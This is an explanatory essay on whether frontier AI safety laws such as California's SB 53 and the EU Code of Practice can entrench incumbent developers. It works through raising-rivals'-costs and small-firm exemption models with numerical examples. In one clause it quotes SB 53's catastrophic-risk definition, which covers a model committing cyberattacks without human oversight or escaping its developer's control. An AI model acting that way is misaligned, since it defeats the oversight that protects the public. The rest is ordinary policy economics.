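# Designing AI safety requirements that incumbents cannot turn against their competitors

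## How a safety rule can favour the firms it binds

Frontier AI safety rules are duties that governments place on the companies developing the most capable AI models. Since 2024, lawmakers in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have adopted such rules, mainly to prevent catastrophes such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack on its own. Complying with the rules costs money. If that cost burdens small companies more than large ones, a safety rule also changes who can compete, and it may leave an incumbent (a firm already established in the market) better off than before. The loser is usually an entrant, a firm that has just entered the market or is considering it. Regulators of medicines, banks and polluting industries faced this problem long before AI regulators did.

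### What the duties require

The rules for frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day, closely resemble one another. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary codes and finds four duties in all of them. A developer must write a safety framework, a document describing how it will manage severe risks. It must also publish that framework, often with sensitive parts removed, assess its models for dangerous capabilities, and take measures against the dangers it finds. Nearly all nine also require developers to secure a model's weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to copy it. Many require them to report serious incidents to the authorities.

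California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. The text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

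Testing for such risks is skilled work, described most fully in the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the code's text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, most tests need at least 20 business days. Testers should have something like a doctorate or three years' relevant experience, and they need a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible and enough computing power for repeated runs. They must try at least as hard as a real attacker would to elicit dangerous behaviour. The code's security duties range from encrypting the model's weights to running background checks on staff who can access them.

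Legislators have argued most over independent evaluators, the outside bodies that test a developer's models or review its risk assessments. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a demanding version, in which third parties with deep access to unpublished company information check a company's practices against standards and verify its safety claims. New York and California legislators both included mandatory outside evaluation in drafts and then removed it, as CSIS recounts, while Illinois legislators kept it. One draft of California's SB 53 would have delayed the audits until 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to the State Assembly's analysis of the bill.

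### Fixed and variable costs

The cost of complying with a rule can be fixed, meaning it does not depend on how much a firm sells, or variable, meaning it grows with sales. Suppose a set of safety duties costs every developer $10 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, but 20% for one with $50 million.

Now suppose the duties cost every company 1% of its revenue instead. The large company pays $100 million and the small one $500,000, and their relative position barely changes. In general, compliance costs a firm a share of its revenue equal to F/R + v, where F is the fixed cost, R is revenue and v is the variable cost per dollar of revenue. As a firm grows, F/R shrinks while v stays the same.

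Most frontier safety duties impose largely fixed costs. A laboratory that tests whether a model can help with a biological weapon does much the same work whether the model has ten thousand users or a hundred million. Testing costs rise with the number of models a company releases rather than with its sales. The cost of monitoring customers for misuse, however, rises with traffic. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned, points out that companies bear the cost of incident reporting only when something goes wrong.

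The $10 million is an illustration, and official estimates for paperwork alone are far lower. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) examines a reporting rule that the US Commerce Department had proposed for developers of advanced models. The department expected the rule to take 5,000 hours a year in total across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Trade associations called the total much too low, and Rinehart notes that agencies often base such figures on one analyst's judgement. But even several times 333 hours of paperwork would not put a company that can afford to train a frontier model out of business, so a burden heavy enough to matter would have to come from testing, security or delay.

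Revenue may also be the wrong measure of a firm's ability to bear compliance costs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that an organization's capacity to undergo scrutiny tends to rise with its resources, and that compliance would be a small fraction of the cost of development. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the cost of producing frontier systems at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. For an entrant with $50 million in sales and $500 million of investors' money to spend on training, $10 million in compliance costs would equal 20% of sales but only 2% of the training budget.

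This objection is probably right for companies at the frontier, but it is weaker for a developer that gets near the frontier cheaply. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, purportedly cost only $6 million to train, although CSIS adds that the total spending behind it seems to have been much higher. $10 million would exceed a $6 million training bill.

### Three meanings of "favouring incumbents"

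Critics of AI regulation often run together three complaints that could each be true without the others. The Washington Examiner's *The political economy of artificial intelligence*, an opinion piece, makes all three within a few sentences: AI incumbents often write the rules, guardrails "double as moats", and the banking laws that followed the 2008 crisis entrenched big banks because those banks could afford compliance departments.

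A safety rule can burden small firms more without anyone having planned it. The EU code appears to contain an example. To avoid needless repeat tests, it lets a developer skip outside evaluation of a new model that is no riskier than a "safe reference model", meaning one that has already been through a full assessment or was on the market before the code came out. The developer must also know the reference model well. The code presumes that knowledge for a company's own models, but to use another company's model as the reference, a developer needs all the information that a full assessment would require, including the parameters. An incumbent with an assessed model therefore has a shortcut that a newcomer with its first model will often lack. *Certified Safe* (2024), a study of rules under which developers need official approval, likewise treats lobbying by larger firms as only one way that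 approval could come to burden small and entering firms.

Incumbents may also support a rule because it burdens their rivals. Economists call this "raising rivals' costs", and a firm can gain from it even when its own costs rise. The large company in the calculation above might pay its 0.1% to get rid of a competitor, and economic models show when this would be profitable.

A company's support for a safety rule is, on its own, poor evidence that it wants to hold back competitors. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, applies the "Bootlegger and Baptist" theory to AI. The name comes from American bans on Sunday liquor sales, which Baptists supported on principle and bootleggers supported because the bans brought them business. Sincere safety advocates and self-interested companies can likewise back the same AI rule, and the institute argues that the result may favour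 incumbents as much as if industry alone had lobbied for it.

Incumbents write some rules themselves, wholly or in large part. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the technology companies that call for regulation often play a decisive part in shaping the statutes. This is a form of regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the regulated firms, or some of them, instead of the public. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) points to industry's greater expertise, the movement of staff between agencies and companies, and influence over what reaches the agenda as sources of capture, none of which requires bribery.

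Industry influence can also weaken a rule. Opposition to mandatory outside evaluation in New York made the final law less demanding for every developer it covers. A captured rule can be too weak to protect the public or too costly for entrants.

Who should write AI safety rules is still disputed. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, suggests that who writes the rules could matter as much as what they contain. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading American developers, to write it.

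A rule's advantage to incumbents is strategic only when they back the rule for its effect on rivals or write it to suit themselves. Even then the rule may be worth having, because its backers' motives do not affect whether a test catches a dangerous model. Self-interested backing is still a reason to check the text for clauses that cost rivals a great deal and add little safety. The same check is worth doing when no incumbent has shown any interest, because a fixed cost can drive firms out of a market even if nobody intends it.

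### The dilemma

Exempting small firms from a rule spares them its fixed cost, and other fields do this routinely. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gives the example of American businesses with under $500,000 in annual revenue, which can be exempt from record-keeping duties under federal labour law. With AI, an exemption can defeat the purpose of the rule, because the danger comes from what a model can do, whatever the size of the company that made it.

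SB 53 places heavier duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, each large enough to count as a frontier model under the law, but one has $600 million in annual revenue and the other $400 million. Only the first must publish a safety framework and summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, though the other must still report incidents and publish basic facts about its model.

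In the findings at the head of the act, which AGORA reproduces, California's legislators declared an aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They also accepted that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be necessary. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, in 2024, he warned that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered. *The California Report* cautions against generic measures of company size for this reason, with DeepSeek as its example. It adds that Anthropic and OpenAI have fairly few employees, while a size test could cover a large company from another industry that is only trying AI out.

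A rule that binds every company can also reduce competition for the largest, for example if a $10 million compliance bill drives out companies with $50 million in revenue. Government then has fewer companies to learn from and depends more on the expertise of those that remain. A rule's coverage can also widen without anyone deciding that it should. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter assumed that it would bind about 5 to 15 companies. In their statement, which the Future of Life Institute publishes with the text, they warned that the AI Act's threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years.

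Someone who fears catastrophe above all might accept a market of three or four closely watched developers. But anyone who also worries about prices, or about a few companies controlling a powerful technology, has reason to object to that market if a better-designed rule could provide the same safety with more competition.

A rule could instead use a capability trigger, which means it applies when tests show that a model can do something dangerous, whoever made it. This fits the danger much better than revenue does, but no one knows whether the rule applies until someone has run the tests. A developer can estimate its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, abbreviated FLOP) before training starts, whereas *The California Report* notes that evaluation results arrive only after development. A small firm might therefore have to pay for testing just to learn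 that it has no further obligations.

### Three designs

The main proposals for easing the dilemma differ in how they distribute the cost. A tiered design imposes duties only above a threshold, such as one for revenue or training compute. A scaled design increases duties or charges gradually with a firm's size or its model's capability. A shared design has firms or a public body provide testing, data or tools in common, so no firm has to pay for all of them alone.

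Lawmakers can combine a compute threshold with other measures. The EU's regime starts from such a threshold, and its code of practice then lets smaller companies give less detail in their model reports and encourages developers to share evaluation methods and infrastructure.

Most evidence on how the designs perform has to come from outside AI. The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement to follow a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). California and New York enacted their laws in late 2025. These rules are too recent for a before-and-after comparison of how many developers enter or leave the market. Ball and Ramakrishnan also count only five to ten frontier developers in the United States, and if one left, there could be many explanations.

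Regulation of medicines, banking and the environment offers decades of data on far more firms, under similarly structured rules. Drug makers pay for trials before they sell anything. American banks with $250 billion or more in assets face extra scrutiny, and the Clean Air Act requires permits for plants that could emit more than 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the type of plant. Researchers can check whether firms cluster just below such thresholds, and whether fewer firms enter once a rule takes effect. They can also use these records to test claims like the Washington Examiner's assertion about big banks.

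These precedents from other industries carry over to AI imperfectly. An established bank or cement works pays for compliance out of its revenue, whereas an AI entrant may rely on investors' money. Building codes and pesticide rules also govern things that stay in one place, and *The California Report* stresses that computing does not. A developer that finds one jurisdiction's rules too expensive may be able to train its model in another and still reach many of the same users. That would reduce the harm to competition, but it would also reduce the protection by about as much.

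## Economic models: when a cost imposed on every firm profits one of them

Economists learned from the Pennington case of the 1960s how a firm can gain from a rise in its own costs. A large American coal producer was accused of inducing the miners' union to drive up wages, including those the producer itself paid. The economist Oliver Williamson explained in 1968 why a producer might want this. As *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) summarises it, the dominant firms relied more on capital and their smaller competitors more on labour, so an industry-wide wage contract raised the smaller firms' costs by more.

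Suppose labour costs a large mine $2 per ton of coal and a small mine $5, and wages rise by 20%. The large mine's cost goes up by 40 cents a ton and the small mine's by $1. If buyers still need the small mines' coal, the price has to rise by about $1 to keep those mines open. The large mine then earns about 60 cents more on every ton.

### A dominant firm and its small rivals

Salop and Scheffman built a formal model of this strategy. In their model, one dominant firm sets the price and faces a "competitive fringe" of rivals, each too small to influence the price. A fringe firm keeps producing until its marginal cost, the cost of one more unit, equals the price. The dominant firm's residual demand at each price is the quantity customers want minus the quantity the fringe supplies.

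A rule that raises the fringe's marginal cost makes the fringe supply less at every price. The dominant firm can then sell its old output at a higher price, and that price increase is the rise in its residual demand. Its profit is its output times the gap between price and average cost (total cost divided by output). So if residual demand rises by more than average cost does, the firm makes more money even at its old output, and it can usually make still more by adjusting its output.

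How far residual demand rises depends on how customers and rivals respond to price. Suppose a rule raises the fringe's marginal cost by m dollars, and each $1 increase in price leads the fringe to supply s more units and customers to buy d fewer. The dominant firm can then sell its old output for m × s/(s + d) dollars more per unit. With m = 1, s = 3 and d = 1, that is 75 cents, so the dominant firm gains from any such rule that adds less than 75 cents to its own average cost. If customers are more sensitive to price, with d = 9, the figure drops to 25 cents.

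Raising rivals' costs is more attractive than predatory pricing, in which a firm sells below cost to ruin its rivals and hopes to recover the losses later. It can be profitable from the start, and Salop and Scheffman (1987) stress that it can work without driving rivals out of the market. A mandatory product standard might even cost the dominant firm almost nothing.

The wider effects of raising costs can be hard to predict. *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1986) shows that the price can fall, for example if higher costs also make the fringe's supply more responsive to price, which gives the dominant firm a reason to charge less. Rivals' profits can even rise if the price increases by more than their average cost.

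All of this works through marginal cost. The largely fixed costs of frontier safety duties don't change marginal cost, so residual demand doesn't change either. Salop and Scheffman discuss such costs only briefly, noting that a large enough rise in average cost makes some fringe firms leave and stops others from entering. Exit and entry therefore matter much more for AI than in the coal example.

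### Raising everybody's fixed costs

*Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) focuses on firms leaving the market. In its model, several identical firms compete, and one of them can raise every firm's fixed costs, for example by lobbying for a rule. The firms then choose their prices or outputs, knowing the size and source of the increase. Any firm can avoid its fixed cost by not producing.

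A small market under Cournot competition illustrates the mechanism. Firms choose how much to produce, and the price adjusts until everything sells. Suppose the highest price any customer would pay is 12 above marginal cost, and each extra unit on the market lowers the price by 1. With n firms, each produces 12/(n + 1) units and earns a margin of 12/(n + 1) on each unit. Each firm's profit before fixed costs is therefore (12/(n + 1))², which is 9 with three firms and 16 with two.

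If each firm has a fixed cost of 7, three firms each earn 9 − 7 = 2. A fourth firm would lower each firm's profit before fixed costs to 5.76, which is less than the fixed cost, so it stays out.

Now suppose a rule raises the fixed cost to 9. Three firms would only break even, and Hviid and Olczak assume that a firm in that position does not produce, so one leaves. (If the cost rose to 9.01, the assumption would be unnecessary.) The remaining two each earn 16 − 9 = 7. Each pays 2 more in fixed costs but makes 5 more in profit, because the price margin has risen from 3 to 4.

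If the rule raises the fixed cost only to 8, three firms still make money and none leaves. The price stays the same and each firm's profit falls by 1, whereas the harsher rule more than triples the survivors' profit.

| Fixed cost per firm | Firms that remain | Profit before fixed cost | Net profit per firm | Price margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| 9 | 2 | 16 | 7 | 4 |
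| 15 | 2 | 16 | 1 | 4 |
| 16 | 1 | 36 | 20 | 6 |

Incumbents' interest in a stricter rule therefore goes up and down as the cost rises. When the cost reaches 15, one rival has gone, but the two survivors are worse off than at the start. At 16 the second rival leaves, and the last firm earns 20. Hviid and Olczak conclude that a firm able to choose the increase freely would raise the cost to this point. A firm that can raise costs only up to some limit would stop at the lowest level that removes as many rivals as the limit allows.

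*Rent Increasing Costs* (Langenfeld and Morris, 1990), by contrast, studies a group of identical firms that agree on restrictions affecting their own costs, without disadvantaging anyone. Such a group can profit by making its marginal costs rise more steeply with output, because every member then produces less and the price rises. In the paper's numerical example, the price goes from 62 to 75. The group never profits from raising its own fixed costs. As with the increase from 7 to 8, when no firm leaves, a higher fixed cost is simply a loss.

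### Why the result is not a quirk of the numbers

Hviid and Olczak's Proposition 1 covers a much wider range of markets. Write π(n) for each firm's profit before fixed costs when there are n firms, and F for the fixed cost. The proof takes four steps:

1. Before the increase, the market holds as many firms as it can, so one more would not cover its fixed cost: π(n + 1) ≤ F.
2. Each firm's net profit, π(n) − F, is therefore at most π(n) − π(n + 1). In the example, 2 is less than 9 − 5.76 = 3.24.
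3. Raising the fixed cost to π(n) removes one firm. Each survivor then earns π(n − 1) − π(n), or 16 − 9 = 7.
4. The survivors are sure to gain if π(n − 1) − π(n) is larger than π(n) − π(n + 1).

The inequality in step 4 means that per-firm profit is convex in the number of firms, so each additional firm lowers the others' profit by less than the previous one did. In the example, per-firm profit falls by 20 when a second firm enters, by 7 when a third does, and by 3.24 when a fourth does. Each new firm takes a share of the industry's profit and makes competition fiercer, and both effects are strongest when there are few firms. Hviid and Olczak say this convexity holds in all Cournot models, and prove it for a standard model in which firms sell differentiated products and compete on price.

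Convexity is sufficient but not necessary, because Step 2 gives only the most a firm could have been earning before, and a firm that was earning less has more to gain.

For the same reason, a firm gains far more from a rival's exit in a concentrated market. With the numbers above, when one of ten firms leaves, each survivor's profit before fixed costs rises by only 0.25. The increase is 1.76 when one of five leaves and 7 when one of three leaves. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten frontier AI developers in the United States, so the gain in AI is modest but real, and it would grow if the number of developers fell.

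### Which firm leaves

Proposition 1 assumes that the firm that raised the costs stays in the market, but the arithmetic doesn't guarantee this. When the fixed cost reaches 9, one of three identical firms leaves, and it could be the one that lobbied for the rule.

Hviid and Olczak defend the assumption with forward induction, which means inferring a player's plans from a move it has already made. A firm that planned to leave would not have raised the fixed cost, because it would earn 2 by doing nothing and 0 by leaving. Rivals that see the increase should infer that the firm plans to stay, and one of them should then leave. If there are two or more rivals, the argument does not determine which one leaves.

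This is a lot to expect of a real company in financial trouble. The firm with the least money probably exits first, whatever it infers about the others. The assumption therefore looks safe for a rich incumbent but much less so for a mid-sized developer that asks for expensive rules.

If the firm does stay, it can profit even when the rule raises its own costs more than its rivals'. Suppose the rule adds 2 to each rival's fixed cost and one rival leaves. The firm behind the rule still gains as long as its own fixed cost rises by less than 7. Hviid and Olczak show that, in a market with two firms and straight-line demand, a higher-cost firm would still pay to exclude a lower-cost one, provided the gap in marginal cost is under about a tenth of the difference between the highest price any customer would pay and the average marginal cost. Customers are then left with only the less efficient producer.

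A fixed cost smaller than a rival's current profit may also be enough to make it leave. With two firms in the example, each earns 16 before fixed costs. But if the rival expects the other firm to produce 6 units, as a monopolist would, it can earn at most 9 before fixed costs, so a fixed cost of 9 is enough to make it leave.

### The exit test

In these models, a rule that imposes a fixed cost benefits incumbents only if it makes a rival leave or keeps an entrant out. A rival leaves if the rule's cost is at least as large as its remaining profit, meaning its revenue minus the other costs it could avoid by leaving. In the example that profit is 2, so competition survives a cost of 1 but not a cost of 2.

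Compliance costs as a share of revenue cannot show, on their own, whether a small developer will leave the market. If marginal cost is 10, each of the three firms sells 3 units at a price of 13 and has revenue of 39. If marginal cost is 100, each sells 3 units at 103 and has revenue of 309. A cost increase of 2 is about 5% of revenue in the first market and 0.6% in the second, yet a firm leaves in both cases.

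Many AI entrants have no profit yet, so for them the equivalent of remaining profit is the value of their expected returns minus the money they still have to spend. Suppose an entrant needs another $500 million and its investors value the returns at $520 million today. A one-time cost of $10 million would leave the project worth doing. The same cost every year for five years would total around $40 million in today's money, and the investors would do better to invest elsewhere.

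Money already spent drops out of this comparison, which favours incumbents. Suppose that 4 of the original fixed cost of 7 is sunk, so a firm cannot recover it by leaving. An existing firm would then lose 9 − 3 = 6 by leaving, and will stay if a rule adds 2 to its costs. A potential third firm has not yet spent anything, so it counts the full 7 and stays out. A rule of a given cost is therefore more likely to deter a new firm than to make an existing one leave, and the firms it deters may never appear in records of departures.

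Hviid and Olczak also suggest that firms that cannot recover their costs by leaving may stay and compete less hard. They cite a 2004 experiment in which participants facing large fixed costs used their prices to signal to one another that they wanted less competition.

The exit test does not cover every safety duty. Monitoring customers for misuse is a variable cost, so a dominant firm could gain from a requirement to do it, in the way Salop and Scheffman describe, even if every rival survived.

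### Firms bidding for a rule

Firms that want a rule may not get it, because the firms that stand to lose from it will resist. *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* (Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz, 1984) treats this contest as an auction. Firms "bid" with lobbying, lawsuits, commissioned reports and campaign contributions, and no group will bid more than it stands to gain or lose.

They consider three ways in which a government might respond. If one group has completely captured the regulator, any rule that benefits that group passes. If the regulator follows the higher bid, a rule passes only when the winners gain more than the losers lose, meaning that the industry's total profit rises. If the regulator is unwilling to harm any producer, a rule passes only when both groups gain.

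Under the second of these, the increase in fixed cost from 7 to 9 would pass, because the two surviving firms would gain 5 each and bid 10 in total, while the departing firm would lose 2 and bid 2. The increase to 8 would fail because all three firms would oppose it. Customers lose from the increase to 9, but the model assumes they are too scattered to bid.

Which rule supporters choose also depends on how much they have to spend to win. Salop and colleagues compare one rule that brings its supporters 100 and costs its opponents 80 with another that brings 90 and costs 50. If supporters need only threaten to outspend their opponents, they choose the first. If they have to spend as much as their opponents would lose, they choose the second, because it nets them 40 rather than 20. In that second case, supporters who can choose among all possible rules pick the one that a cartel of the whole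 industry would have picked.

Salop and colleagues call keeping out new production a "better buy" than constraining established competitors, because a firm with sunk costs has more to lose and will fight harder. In the example with sunk costs, driving out an established rival takes a cost increase of 6, while keeping out an entrant takes an increase of 2. Each firm would spend up to that amount to prevent its exclusion. Either firm's extra supply would have lowered the price by the same amount.

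For simplicity, the auction model assumes that each group of firms can act as one, although every member would prefer the others to pay for the lobbying, and that legislators are passive sellers. *Market Competition and Political Influence* (Foarta, Callander and Sugaya, 2021) instead models a policymaker with its own interests, which can set a minimum technology standard that only the leading firm meets and take a share of the extra profit. At first, the leader's technical advantage and its political protection reinforce each other. But a leader that gets far enough ahead no longer needs protection and will not pay for it, so beyond some point the policymaker lets the follower back in to make protection valuable again.

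The leader anticipates this and stops investing just short of that point, so customers do not benefit. The market is left with a protected monopolist whose technology has stopped improving. This result assumes a policymaker who cares only about its own share, which is probably too harsh a description of most legislatures. Still, a safety standard that only the market leader can meet is close to the instrument in the model, which suggests that such a standard could slow the leader down as well as shut others out.

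### Telling exclusion from ordinary competition

Critics accept much of the algebra but doubt that it is useful. Firms raise each other's costs all the time by competing well. In *Turning Back the Antitrust Clock*, Boudreaux discusses the American coffee market of the 1970s, where staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an antitrust agency, considered Maxwell House's response to the arrival of Folgers predatory. The response included coupons, a new brand, more advertising and free teddy bears, most of which customers presumably liked. Boudreaux adds that rivals can defend themselves. If a firm tries to buy up the best supplies of an input, for example, its competitors can bid for them too.

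*Anticompetitive Exclusion* (Krattenmaker and Salop, 1986) proposed a two-step test for identifying harmful exclusion. The first step is to determine whether the conduct unavoidably and significantly raises competitors' costs. If it does, the second step is to determine whether this lets the firm raise its own price above the competitive level. The second step is needed because conduct can harm competitors without harming competition.

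In *Exclusion and Antitrust*, Krattenmaker and Salop use the example of Alcoa, an aluminium producer that allegedly contracted with electric utilities in 1914 to withhold power from its rivals. They explain that the rivals would not have been harmed if they could have bought enough power elsewhere at no extra cost. Even if the rivals' costs had risen, customers would not have been harmed as long as competition from other aluminium producers, imports or stainless steel kept Alcoa from raising its prices.

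The test gives sensible results in the Cournot example. A fixed cost of 8 passes because it raises rivals' costs but leaves the price unchanged. A fixed cost of 9 fails because it raises the margin from 3 to 4. For AI, the second step means looking beyond the companies a rule covers. The remaining companies may gain little power over price after a rule drives out a small American developer if customers can easily switch to foreign models, or to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

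Liebeler, in *Exclusion and Efficiency*, replied that the test covers far too much conduct. He argued that costs and prices also rise when quality improves, and that property rights raise rivals' costs by design. An orange grower who puts up a fence, for example, makes fruit more expensive for a neighbour who used to take it for free. He added that the test compares prices with a "competitive level" that no court can observe. This last objection is the most serious in practice, although a before-and-after comparison of prices, or of the number of firms, partly answers it.

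Scheffman later agreed with much of the criticism. In *20 Years of Raising Rivals' Costs*, Scheffman and Higgins concede that the theory gives no guidance on how to tell cost-raising from "competition on the merits" and produces many false positives. Scheffman recalls working as an FTC economist on a case against the eight largest American oil companies, which the agency suspected of squeezing independent petrol sellers. The companies' documents were full of worry about the independents, but the sales figures showed the independents gaining market share, largely by selling fuel they had bought from the big companies.

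Scheffman and Higgins are sceptical except where a dominant firm or a colluding group misuses legal or governmental processes to exclude competitors. Krattenmaker and Salop likewise found that, Alcoa aside, cases of pure exclusion mainly involved the misuse of government. The defences the critics point to are also weakest here, because a firm cannot answer a statute with a competing offer, as a coffee company can by matching a coupon, and a legal duty binds whether or not customers like it. Regulation is therefore the most plausible setting for the theory, though any particular rule may not be a case of it. Scheffman's experience with the oil companies is a reason to check whether small firms are in fact shrinking before asking who wanted them to.

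### What the models leave out

The largest omission from these models is the harm that a rule prevents. Salop and colleagues acknowledge that a regulation can both correct a market failure and enrich some producers, so the public-interest and self-interested explanations for it are often compatible. Their model can sometimes rule out the self-interested explanation, if the rule would not have been a profitable way to raise rivals' costs, but it cannot show that a profitable rule is bad.

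In the Cournot example, when the fixed cost rises from 7 to 9, customers pay 1 more on each of the 8 units they still buy and lose another 0.5 on the unit they give up, for a total loss of 8.5. The two surviving firms gain 10 between them and the departing firm loses 2, which leaves a net loss of 0.5 across customers and firms. If the rule prevents harm worth more than 0.5, it is worth having, even though customers lose and the surviving firms profit.

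The smaller increase, to 8, costs customers nothing and the three firms 1 each, for a total of 3. That total makes it the more expensive rule, because three firms rather than two keep paying fixed costs. Few people would judge a rule by this total alone, since it counts a dollar of profit for incumbents the same as a dollar for customers and leaves out the value of anything a third company might have invented.

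A company's exit can also change the danger. If the company was the one least able to keep a dangerous model secure, its exit serves part of the rule's purpose. But if its customers move to a developer outside the law's reach, the rule has reduced competition without removing the danger. Neither outcome can arise in Hviid and Olczak's model, because its firms are identical and harmless.

Safety rules might also increase demand. If testing makes hospitals or banks more willing to buy AI models, every developer that complies sells more, and a small one that would otherwise have failed might survive. Salop and colleagues set aside the possibility that a cost-raising rule improves the product. Hviid and Olczak assume the rule applies to every firm in the market, but a legislature worried about small firms can exempt them.

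## Economic models: when to exempt small firms

Exempting small firms keeps them in the market but gives up whatever the rule would have achieved at those firms. In *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, Brock and Evans (1985) worked out when this trade-off can be worthwhile. In their model, a regulator taxes firms for the harm they do to others, for example by polluting. Collecting the tax creates administrative costs for the firm and the regulator. Firms differ in their access to a scarce resource, which Brock and Evans take to be managerial ability.

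Their result depends on economies of scale in compliance: administrative costs are proportionally smaller for larger firms. Treating small firms more lightly can then be "Pareto-superior" to uniform treatment, which means better for some people and worse for nobody. For example, if taxing a small workshop would reduce pollution damage by $2,000 a year but cost the workshop and the agency a combined $3,000 in paperwork, exempting it would save enough to compensate its neighbours in full, with $1,000 left over. At a factory with 100 times the pollution and 10 times the paperwork, the tax would prevent $200,000 of damage for $30,000, so an exemption would be a mistake.

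Brock and Evans claim this only for certain circumstances. The legal scholar Bradford (2004), in *Does Size Matter?*, notes two drawbacks that they acknowledged. Lighter treatment can keep inefficient small firms in business when their operation leaves society worse off, and it can encourage larger firms to become inefficiently small to qualify.

### Where the line falls

Bradford's own model compares the cost and benefit of applying a rule to a single firm. The cost is F + αS, where F is the fixed cost, S is the firm's size and α is the variable cost per unit of size. Bradford argues that a rule's benefit depends almost entirely on how much activity the rule covers, so the benefit is βS, where β is the benefit per unit of size. For example, a lift for disabled people usually does more good in a building that ten thousand people enter each day than in one that two people do.

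A firm should be exempt if the cost exceeds the benefit:

F + αS > βS

Subtracting αS from both sides and dividing by β − α, the net benefit per unit of size, gives the exemption line:

S < F/(β − α)

Suppose applying a safety rule to a firm costs $5 million a year plus 1 cent per dollar of the firm's revenue, and prevents 6 cents of harm per dollar of revenue. (These and the following figures are illustrations, not estimates.) The net benefit before the fixed cost is 5 cents per dollar, so the exemption threshold is $5 million divided by 0.05, or $100 million in revenue. Applying the rule to a firm with $60 million in revenue would cost $5.6 million and prevent $3.6 million of harm. For a firm with $200 million in revenue, it would cost $7 million and prevent $12 million of harm.

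Richard Pierce, another legal scholar, has argued that small firms cause more than their share of the harm that regulation is meant to prevent. Bradford replies that some exemption would still be efficient. Suppose the benefit of regulating a firm grows with the square root of its revenue, so that it is $10 million for a firm with $100 million in revenue and $5 million for a firm with $25 million. If the fixed cost is $5 million and we ignore variable costs, the exemption threshold drops to $25 million in revenue. Some threshold always remains, because the benefit falls to zero as the firm's size does, while the fixed cost stays the same.

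Regulators can also give small firms lighter duties instead of a full exemption. Suppose a basic version of the rule has a fixed cost of $1 million and a net benefit of 2 cents per dollar of revenue. It is worth applying to firms with more than $50 million in revenue, and it does more net good than the full rule for firms below about $133 million, where 0.02S − 1 equals 0.05S − 5 (S is revenue in millions of dollars). A firm with $110 million in revenue would therefore belong in the basic tier, even though the full rule would also do more good than harm.

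An exemption has its own costs. Officials have to draft and enforce it, firms have to find out whether they qualify, and some firms reorganize so that they do. If these costs total $1 million per exempt firm, the exemption threshold falls from $100 million to $80 million. If they exceed $5 million per firm, no firm should be exempt.

Reducing the fixed cost avoids some of these problems. If shared testing cut F from $5 million to $2.5 million, the line would fall to $50 million. Bradford's example is standardized pension plans, which small American firms could buy for less than custom ones. *Regulation and small business*, an Australian Treasury article by Douglas and Land Pejoska, concludes that easier compliance typically raises the net benefit of regulating small businesses, partly because more of them comply. It also finds that tiering can raise the net benefit but gives small firms a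 reason not to grow.

If applying a rule to a firm does more good than it costs, Bradford thinks the rule should apply even if the firm closes. Merging may also be cheaper than complying separately. Suppose each of five identical firms would have to spend 100 to comply, for a benefit of 90. An exemption seems justified if they stay separate, but if they could merge for 50 and then comply for 350, the rule would produce a benefit of 450 for a total cost of 400.

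In a footnote, Bradford adds that the cost of merging must include any loss of competition. In this example, a loss worth more than 50 would restore the case for the exemption. The formula F/(β − α) leaves out such losses, so it sets the exemption threshold too low where only a few firms compete and a rule would make one leave, as in Hviid and Olczak's model.

### Harm that does not grow with sales

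Bradford recommends measuring a firm's size by whatever increases the rule's benefit, such as hours worked for a minimum wage or pollutants discharged for an environmental rule. Sales can stand in for pollution if the two are closely correlated. In AI, revenue is a reasonable proxy for harms that happen one customer at a time, such as bad medical advice. It is a much worse proxy for the catastrophes that frontier safety rules target, because a single user might cause one, and a thief who copies a model's weights gets the same capabilities regardless of its sales.

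Suppose a set of safety duties costs a developer $5 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of a $100 billion harm. Reducing that chance by 1 in 20,000 prevents $5 million of expected harm a year, so the duties are worth their cost only if the reduction is larger than that. This threshold doesn't depend on revenue, so it is the same for a company with $20 million in sales as for one with $20 billion.

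Most rules for AI developers would reduce some harms of each kind. If B is the part of the benefit that does not depend on size, a firm should be exempt when F + αS > B + βS, so the line becomes:

S < (F − B)/(β − α)

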